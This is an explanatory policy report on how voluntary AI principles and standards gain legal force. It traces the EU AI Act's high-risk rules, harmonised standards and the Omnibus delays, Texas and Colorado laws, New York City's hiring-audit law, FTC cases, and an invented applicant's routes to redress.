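From 2 December 2027, a company will have to assess new recruitment software against legal requirements before selling it in the EU. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, states those requirements in broad terms, such as "sufficiently representative" data, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows the right standards is legally presumed to comply, a benefit no voluntary certificate offers.

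### From a list of questions to a list of duties

In April 2019, six weeks before the OECD adopted its Principles, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines contain seven voluntary requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. In July 2020 the group turned them into a questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), that organisations could use to review their own systems.

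One ALTAI question was whether the organisation had provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely, but an organisation could answer "no" and carry on. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure". The wording barely changed, but once the article applies, a supplier cannot lawfully sell a new high-risk system that lacks such a procedure.

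The Commission decided which parts of the guidelines should become law. Its white paper of February 2020 proposed binding rules for high-risk uses, covering training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Environmental well-being did not become a requirement for high-risk systems, but Article 95 of the Act lists it among the subjects for voluntary codes of conduct.

### What became of each demand

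The table compares demands from the OECD Principles and the Universal Guidelines with the Act's current articles, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Apart from the ban on social scoring and the voluntary codes, the provisions in the table cover only high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. A similarity doesn't prove that one text came from the other. The Act's preamble refers to the 2019 ethics guidelines but does not mention the Universal Guidelines.

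| Demand | Nearest provision in the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout a system's life | Article 9 | Became a duty |
| Assure data quality and provenance | Article 10 | Became a duty, with an added check for bias |
| Keep records that make results traceable | Article 12, on automatic logs | Became a duty |
| Ensure accuracy and security | Article 15, "appropriate" levels | Became a duty, without a figure |
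| Name the responsible institution | Articles 16 and 49, the supplier's name on the product and in a database | Narrowed: private employers need not register their use |
| Have a person make the final decision | Article 14, human oversight | Narrowed |
| Shut down a system people cannot control | Article 20, corrective action | Changed: the trigger is non-compliance |
| No general-purpose government score | Article 5, social scoring | Wider in some ways, narrower in others |
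| No secret profiling | Article 26, telling people about high-risk systems | The ban vanished |
| Evaluate benefits before deployment | None | Vanished |
| Protect the environment | Article 95, voluntary codes | Remained voluntary |

The Universal Guidelines ban any general-purpose score that a national government gives its residents. Article 5 also covers companies and city authorities, but only when a score based on people's behaviour or characteristics leads to unfavourable treatment that is either disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A ministry that kept a general score without yet using it against anyone would breach the Guideline but probably not the Act. The Act would probably prohibit a letting agency from refusing tenants because of a score drawn from their dating profiles, although the Guideline would not apply.

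The EU AI Act does not specifically ban secret profiling. Organisations that use a high-risk AI system to make or support decisions about people must tell those people they are using it, although police forces follow separate rules. An employer would therefore have to tell applicants that software ranks them. A shop that profiles customers for advertising would not normally have this duty, though data protection law would still apply.

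On human oversight, the Act is closer to the OECD's wording than to the Guidelines'. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits and reverse its output. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require anyone to open every application, so an employer whose software rejects 500 people overnight has much the same defence as under the OECD's wording. An authority could reply, however, that a recruiter who never looks at the applications is not overseeing the system.

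The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Guidelines require only one person.

A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of complying with those rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. Workday argues in the American case that recruiters make the final decision, but that argument would probably not exempt its software from the EU rules.

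Data governance gained the most when the principles became law. Besides covering data quality and provenance, Article 10 requires suppliers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. But data still need only be "sufficiently" representative and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a lets suppliers of high-risk systems use such data if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article gives employers similar permission but states that this creates no obligation to look for bias. The European Union added the article through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus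 on AI.

The Act's rule on corrective action is broader than the Guidelines' termination duty. A supplier with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, even if the system is fully under control. The duty could therefore apply to a recruitment tool that marks down older applicants, although the supplier can correct the tool and keep selling it. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand action against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's safety or fundamental rights.

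### The presumption of conformity

EU product law has relied on the same arrangement for decades, in areas such as toys and lifts. For a supplier of CV-ranking software, it would work as follows:

1. The Act sets out essential requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, on subjects such as risk management, data, oversight and accuracy.
2. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write standards that give these requirements technical detail.
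3. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then a harmonised standard with legal effect.
4. Authorities presume that a supplier following the standard meets the requirements it covers.
5. The supplier, or in some cases an outside body, assesses the system against all the requirements. The supplier signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

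Suppose a future standard called for suppliers to compare their training data with the working population of each country where they sell. A supplier that did so would be presumed to have "sufficiently representative" data, and an authority that disagreed would have to explain why the data was still inadequate. Because standards are voluntary, another supplier could use a different method, but it would itself have to justify that method.

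A manufacturer that relies on a cited standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut that presumption with evidence. A supplier relying on a perfect cybersecurity standard would still have to show that its data was good enough. The European Commission therefore overstated the effect when it replied to a complaint about the process by writing that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant".

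### Which systems may assess themselves

Most stand-alone high-risk systems never go to an outside assessor. The Act calls these assessors "notified bodies" because national governments designate them and notify the Commission.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit, essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | The supplier, whether or not it follows harmonised standards |
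| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | The supplier, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment.

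For recruitment software, the procedure is what ISO/IEC calls a first-party assessment, in which the supplier checks its own quality-management system, technical documents and development process. Nobody outside the company has to see the selection ratio before the product goes on sale. Unlike with a voluntary self-declaration, an authority can later demand the documents and order the product off the market.

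### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not count

Following a standard gives a supplier the presumption of conformity only if the standard is cited in the Official Journal, however good it may be. The Commission has cited one AI standard, EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, wrote for the Act. A supplier that follows EN 18286 has the presumption even without a certificate. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so a certificate for that standard does not give a company the presumption.

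The two standards also have different aims. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives, whereas in the European standard quality means compliance, as Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* when the standard was still a draft. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the European standard as translating Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management, into controls that organisations can carry out and audit.

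The invented company from the earlier example had a certificate for its CV-ranking software, left its video-interview product out of scope and aimed for a selection ratio of at least 60%. Under Article 17, it could not leave out the video product if it sold it in the EU, because the article applies to the supplier of every high-risk system, and software that evaluates job candidates is high-risk. An assessor could also ask how the 60% target fits the duty to prevent discriminatory bias. But Article 17 sets no minimum ratio, so the company could still defend a low one.

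Much of the paperwork for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably be useful under the European standard too. Small suppliers may need less of it, because the Omnibus lets independent small and medium-sized companies meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, under guidelines the Commission has to write.

### One standard cited, the rest in draft

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

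All the other standards, which are to cover subjects such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity, were still in development in October. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity text was circulating as a draft in July. The only cited standard concerns how a supplier organises its work, so no standard yet gives a presumption of conformity for a system's data, accuracy or human oversight.

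Whether EN 18286 gives suppliers a presumption of conformity with Article 17 is open to argument. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer way to show compliance with that article. But Article 40 attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies refers to Articles 9 to 15. The Omnibus added a paragraph that mentions a presumption for the later articles too, but it left the original sentence unchanged. The Commission probably believes that the presumption extends to Article 17, since it would otherwise have had little reason to cite the standard, but a supplier in a dispute might still have to persuade a court.

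### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| In regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union gave two reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported.

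Many systems will remain exempt after the new dates. If a supplier lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A CV-ranking product launched in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2032 without meeting them, and the employers using it would also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, which might discourage them from improving a biased product. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model every month counts as a significant change.

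### Whether the law had to wait

The practical case for the delay is that, without standards, each supplier has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and authorities in 27 countries may disagree with its answer. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to manage this, but small ones may struggle. The missing standards would also have had a direct legal effect on suppliers of biometric systems and some products, who could not have assessed their own systems and would have needed notified bodies to do it.

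The case is much weaker for recruitment software. Its suppliers assess their own products with or without standards, and the requirements are in the Act itself. Article 41 also lets the Commission write "common specifications" in place of standards, with the same presumption of conformity, when standards bodies miss a deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. According to the Omnibus, these specifications were also late.

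A ban in the Omnibus is evidence that an open-ended technical duty can start without a standard. It prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image generator is exempt if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against such uses. That phrase is at least as vague as "appropriate" accuracy, yet the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus entered into force. Lawmakers evidently considered the harm urgent enough to accept some uncertainty.

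The high-risk rules depend on standards mainly because lawmakers chose to wait for them. That choice disadvantages applicants, whose protection under the Act now starts 16 months later, partly because two private organisations missed their deadlines. Companies whose staff help write standards can gain from a delay, although this doesn't show that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only when standards or other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The final law has fixed dates instead, so another late standard cannot automatically postpone the duties. But the timetable is tight. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the other standards by the end of August 2027 for them to be cited before the rules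 for stand-alone systems apply. If they don't, lawmakers will face pressure for a second postponement.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these duties. It points developers to a code of practice published in July 2025, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

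A developer can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show how it meets its duties, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives it no presumption of conformity. The preamble to the Omnibus says such codes have "limited legal effect", and the Omnibus removes the Commission's power to formally approve the code through an implementing act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show by other means that it complies. The code therefore has more legal effect than the G7's Hiroshima reports, which have none under the Act, but less than a harmonised standard.

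### Private bodies and fundamental rights

The main objection to this arrangement is that it lets private committees make political decisions. For example, the recruitment tool described earlier had a selection ratio of 0.76 but treated qualified applicants from both groups almost equally. If a standard on bias required a selection ratio of at least 0.80, the tool's supplier would get no presumption of conformity on bias. If the standard compared only qualified applicants, the supplier probably would. Engineers can calculate either measure, but a committee that chooses between them is deciding how applicants ought to be treated.

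The public has had little opportunity to see who makes such choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group said that the standards bodies need not disclose who works on the texts and do not publish minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

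The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by pointing to the standards bodies' code of conduct, which includes transparency and is brought to participants' attention at the start of each meeting. That reminder does little for people who are not in the meetings. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission.

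Finished standards can also be hard to access, because standards bodies usually sell them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations, as Euronews (2024) reported. The ruling gives an applicant who wants to know what a supplier had to check a stronger claim to see the standard once it is finished.

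Defenders of the system reply that elected lawmakers wrote the requirements and that standards only fill in the detail. Commission representatives attend the meetings but do not draft the standards, and the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will review the substance of every standard before citing it. Companies do not write the standards alone either, since the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Because the presumption of conformity is rebuttable, an authority can still act against a discriminatory system whose supplier followed every clause.

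This reply works well for a standard like EN 18286, because the Commission can compare the standard's clauses with the detailed list in Article 17. It works less well where the Act is vague. The Commission can check that a bias standard is compatible with Article 10, but a standard based on either measure of fairness might be compatible. The Commission will also review the texts under time pressure, after one embarrassing delay, and a rejection could leave suppliers without a standard when the duties begin.

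More openness would help, and there is now a chance to change the rules. In October 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discussed a Commission proposal to replace the EU's general law on standardisation. But publishing names and minutes would only show who chose the measure of fairness. If the standards committee avoids the choice and lets each supplier set its own threshold, the decision becomes even more private, and a supplier could gain the presumption of conformity by documenting a target of 60%. The Commission could instead set the measure itself through common specifications, which need the backing of a committee of national governments. That would be slower and more contentious, but voters would know who was responsible for the choice.

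## Other ways a voluntary scheme acquires legal effect

A voluntary text can gain legal effect in ways other than citation in the EU's Official Journal. A treaty can oblige governments to act on it, a statute can make it part of a defence, a city can make an audit compulsory, and a customer can write a standard into a contract. A company that falsely claims to follow a standard can also break the law on misleading claims, even if adopting the standard was voluntary.

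### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Convention's principles include transparency, accountability, equality and reliability, and overlap heavily with the OECD's. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the negotiators took other organisations' AI texts into account. But while the OECD "recommends", the Convention states that each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures.

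The treaty is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Four more parties must therefore ratify it. Since the EU is not a member state, at least three of those four must be member states, such as Norway or the UK. Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, urged governments to ratify it.

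Once the treaty is in force, governments must apply it to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, they can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. The EU says it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so the treaty will probably add little for a recruitment software supplier there.

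Voluntary schemes fall under the second option. The explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, allows governments to use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore encourage employers to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or use HUDERIA, and report this as part of its compliance with the treaty. An employer that let its certificate lapse would not be breaking any law. But the government would still have to address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, so a scheme that hardly anyone joined might not be enough.

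The treaty's stricter first drafts covered both public and private actors and gave individuals the right to human review and to see relevant records. Stoyanova found that the negotiators had removed all of this by July 2023. Under the final text, governments must ensure that people have enough information to contest a decision and an effective way to complain. But these requirements apply only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so a country with few such obligations may need to add little.

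Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties within two years of joining. The other parties can make recommendations but cannot fine a government that does too little. Stoyanova nevertheless argues that abstract wording does not necessarily make the obligations weak, and that the principles could guide the development of human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. A rejected applicant might benefit from such an interpretation, but only after a long case against a government.

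### Texas and the NIST defence

The Texas statute *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, bans several uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also bars courts from finding a defendant liable in certain circumstances, one of which mentions NIST's profile for generative AI.

Some lawyers read this as a general reward for following NIST. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, summarises the provision as protecting anyone who substantially complies with NIST's framework or a similar standard, and DLA Piper (2025) also presents compliance as a safe harbour. The statute is narrower. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

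- through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing
- by following state agencies' guidelines
- through an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with the NIST profile or another recognised risk framework

Compliance with the NIST framework is therefore required only for the last route. The clause protects a company that finds the violation by testing its software, even if it follows no framework, but not a company that follows the framework perfectly and never discovers the violation. Read literally, the clause does not require the company to correct what it finds, although a separate provision bars the attorney general from suing a company that fixes a problem within 60 days of receiving notice.

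"Substantially complies" will also be hard to apply. NIST lets users choose which outcomes to pursue, so a judge would have to decide how many are enough. And because the statute refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change the conditions of a Texas defence without any vote in Texas.

Few companies are likely to need the defence, because the attorney general must show intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove it. Recruitment software that selects 300 people from one group for every 500 from another does not breach the Texas ban on that basis alone. The defence applies only to actions under this law, so it would not help a company facing a federal discrimination claim like Mobley's.

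Applicants have little role in enforcing the law. They cannot sue under it, and its online complaints system is for "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in an employment context. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported in June that the state had not sued anyone or imposed any penalties under the law. No court had therefore ruled on the effect of the NIST clause.

### Colorado drops its defence

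Colorado's 2024 AI law went further than Texas's, but the state has since replaced it. The original law imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and users of high-risk AI systems and required yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says companies could also use alignment with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a legal defence. Both of Workday's credentials might therefore have helped its defence in a Colorado case under that law.

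The Colorado AI Act never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April during a legal challenge. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) attributes the change to worries about over-regulation, and cites the EU's decision to delay its own high-risk rules as one sign of them.

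Colorado's replacement statute applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It imposes no duty of care and requires no impact assessment, and GLACIS reports that it also drops the framework defence.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives applicants some of what voluntary schemes leave out. An employer must tell them in advance that software will materially influence its decision. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the software's role in plain language and explain how to get more information, including the names of the tool and its developer. That comes close to the identification duty in the Universal Guidelines.

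Rejected applicants can also ask for "meaningful human review". Under the Colorado statute's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A recruiter who confirmed 500 rejections with one click would not meet this definition. But employers must provide a review only on request and "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 20,000 applicants could argue that reviewing every appeal would cost too much. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt rules that may clarify this.

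| | Texas | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of a private employer | Not to use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | To give notice, explanations and, on request, human review |
| Credit for following NIST | Only with an internal review that finds the violation | None, according to GLACIS |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, or $40,000 a day for a continuing one | $20,000 per violation |
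| Can an applicant sue under it? | No | No |

Federal politicians may still intervene. The White House has pressed for limits on state AI laws since December 2025, but GLACIS noted in June that only Congress or a court can override those laws, and that neither had.

### New York City's compulsory audit

New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, instead of rewarding them for voluntary audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

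The auditor calculates selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.50 after publishing the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the figure as evidence. The audit need not cover age or disability discrimination, both of which Mobley alleges. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide a poor ratio at one of them.

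*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested how the law worked for job seekers. In the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than one employer in 20 had therefore published an audit that an applicant could find.

Employers for which the researchers found no audit did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that relies mainly on its recruiters' opinions may not need an audit, and an outsider cannot distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the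 law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

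A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants who never see a notice may not know they have anything to complain about, and some who do complain may not get through. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so fines could add up, but only if the department finds the violation.

A city in Texas could not try a better version. The Texas statute overrides any local rule on the use of AI.

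### Contracts and public purchasing

A customer can make a standard binding on a supplier through a contract, without any new law. For example, large companies came to expect SOC 2 security reports from their suppliers. For each report, an accounting firm examines whether the supplier's safeguards meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, either on one date or over a period of months. If a contract requires a new report every year, a supplier that doesn't provide one is in breach, and the customer may be able to end the contract or claim damages.

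An employer could use the same method with recruitment software. It could require a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a selection ratio of at least 0.80 on its own vacancies and a right to see the test data. The last two would fill gaps that the certificate leaves. But a small employer usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms. Applicants are not parties to the contract, so they generally cannot enforce it, and if the supplier breaches it, the employer may prefer to accept a discount rather than pursue a dispute.

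Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that would make one party cover liability for another's discriminatory use of automated decision-making, according to Holland & Knight (2026). An employer there could not, for example, use such a clause to pass the cost of its own discrimination to its software supplier.

Governments have more bargaining power than most customers, and additional legal tools. The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard and, in many cases, to report a score for how fully they comply. In September 2025 a research company affiliated with the Georgia Institute of Technology agreed to pay $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle a case over its security. The government alleged, among other things, that the company had reported a score of 98 out of a possible 110 for a computing environment that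 did not really exist. Two members of the university's cybersecurity team started the case under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and share in what it recovers.

The contract made the standard binding, and the False Claims Act imposed financial liability for a false score. The same approach could work for AI if a public employer required bias test results and treated invented figures as fraud.

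A government can put any principle it likes into its contracts. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from suppliers of large language models. Both are as open to interpretation as fairness. A later president could replace these principles, and companies that do not sell to the government could ignore them.

### Claims that a company cannot support

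US law does not generally require companies to promise fairness, but they must not deceive customers about whether they provide it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices under a law that long predates modern AI, and states have similar statutes.

In December 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, which advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this. It also disputed IntelliVision's claims about accuracy, pointing out that the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best in NIST's tests. Taking part in those tests is voluntary, but the FTC used the results to challenge the company's advertising. The settlement barred IntelliVision from making such claims without competent and reliable testing.

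Certifiers can mislead people too. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked the sites every year. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) had found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

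In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton used the state's older deceptive practices act while its newer AI statute went unused. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) reports that he sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the older act within a few days in May 2026. Those suits were not about AI standards, but Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) credits Paxton with the first AI-specific consumer protection action by any state attorney general.

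This route works best against precise statements. "We hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate" is true or false, and so is "our selection ratio is above 0.80" if the company specifies the data. "We follow the OECD Principles" is much harder to disprove because the principles contain many qualifiers. A cautious company can therefore lower its legal risk by making vaguer claims, or none. Even a successful case mainly corrects the advertising. The company may keep selling the same software with a more modest description, and people the software misjudged often receive nothing.

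### Whether certification prepares the way for law or delays it

Papakonstantinou and colleagues see voluntary certification as a complement to regulation that can start sooner. They argue that regulation usually arrives only after significant damage, as it did with social media. They compare AI to economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good product from a bad one discount every seller's claims, so a company that spends money on safety cannot charge more for it. A credible certificate would let buyers reward the better product before anyone is harmed.

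American defence contracting is stronger evidence that a standard can lead to binding rules. Contractors first assessed themselves against NIST's security standard, and the Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that they were not applying it consistently. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a programme that will require many of them to be certified by an outside assessor. Officials did not have to invent the criteria, because the standard had already been in use for years. The EU likewise turned voluntary ethics guidelines into much of the AI Act within about five years.

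Critics fear that a voluntary scheme makes a problem look solved. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tested this in survey experiments about environmental policy and found that modest voluntary measures by companies reduced support for government regulation. If AI certificates have the same effect, a company could benefit from a weak scheme because it might avert a stricter law.

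A voluntary scheme may also fail to improve behaviour in the meantime. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a programme the US chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no outside certification and no real penalties for members that fell short, so the finding is stronger evidence against company pledges and unverified reports than against audited certificates.

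None of this evidence comes from AI certification, and the two sides' examples differ in how much the customer suffers when standards are poor. The Defense Department was both the customer and the author of the rules, and contractors' poor security harmed it directly, so it had good reason to tighten a scheme that was not working. Employers who buy recruitment software do not suffer most of the harm when it wrongly rejects someone, so they have less reason to demand better proof. Certification seems more likely to lead to law where a public authority relies on the results and can see when they are wrong.

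Colorado's 2024 law required companies to prevent discrimination and gave them credit for following recognised frameworks. A few years of cases might have shown directly whether companies with that credit treated people better, but the legislature repealed the law before any company had to comply with it.

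## What a harmed person can enforce: one case under each instrument

Eva, an invented applicant who lives in the Netherlands, applies in December 2026 for a job as a shift manager with a Dutch retailer that operates in several countries. A rejection email arrives at two in the morning. She does not know that an outside supplier's software scored and rejected her application before anyone at the retailer opened it, or that the software marks applicants down for employment gaps. She took three years off to look after her children, as more women than men do, and the software passes 50% of men but only 30% of women. The supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has sold the same version of the software since 2025.

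Eva has no claim under the OECD Principles or the Universal Guidelines, because neither text is binding. She can at most quote them in a letter to the retailer.

### A complaint to a National Contact Point

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are also voluntary for companies, but if a company breaches them, Eva can complain to a National Contact Point. Fifty-two countries have one of these offices, and each office can take complaints about companies operating in or from its country.

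The OECD cannot legislate for companies, and in the Guidelines governments only recommend conduct to them. But governments must run the offices that hear complaints about companies, because a separate OECD Council Decision, the type of OECD text that binds governments, states that adherents "shall set up" these contact points. *The History of National Contact Points and the OECD Guidelines* (Van 't Foort, 2017) describes the result as a unique combination of soft-law guidelines and a legally binding mechanism for implementing them.

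Governments do not owe this duty to Eva. If the Dutch office neglected her case, she could not take it to the OECD herself. Under the OECD's procedural guidance, a government, an official advisory body or OECD Watch can ask a committee to consider whether an office is doing its job, but the committee cannot reach conclusions about the retailer's conduct.

A complaint goes through up to five steps:

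1. If several countries are involved, their offices agree on which one will lead.
2. The office decides whether the complaint merits further examination.
3. If it does, the office offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation.
4. The office publishes a final statement, which may contain recommendations. Some offices also state whether the company observed the Guidelines.
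5. The office checks later whether the company did what it agreed to or what the office recommended.

The offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Individuals submitted 71% of them, but the offices reject most complaints from individuals. The table shows the cases that the offices closed in 2025.

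| Who complained | Cases closed | Share accepted | Rough chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 28 | 39% | 9% |
| Trade unions | 8 | 63% | 15% |
| Civil society groups | 14 | 86% | 20% |

The last column is an estimate based on the 30 accepted cases that ended in 2025, seven of which produced an agreement. It assumes that this rate is the same for every kind of complainant. Eva might do better if a trade union or campaign group complained for her, although such groups may choose stronger cases.

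Accepted cases took an average of 29 months, about twice as long as the OECD recommends. The retailer could also refuse to take part, which was the main reason cases ended without agreement. The office would then probably publish recommendations, as offices did in 96% of the cases without an agreement, but it could not order the retailer to do anything. In 2025, offices followed up on recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and the offices drew no conclusion about the other two.

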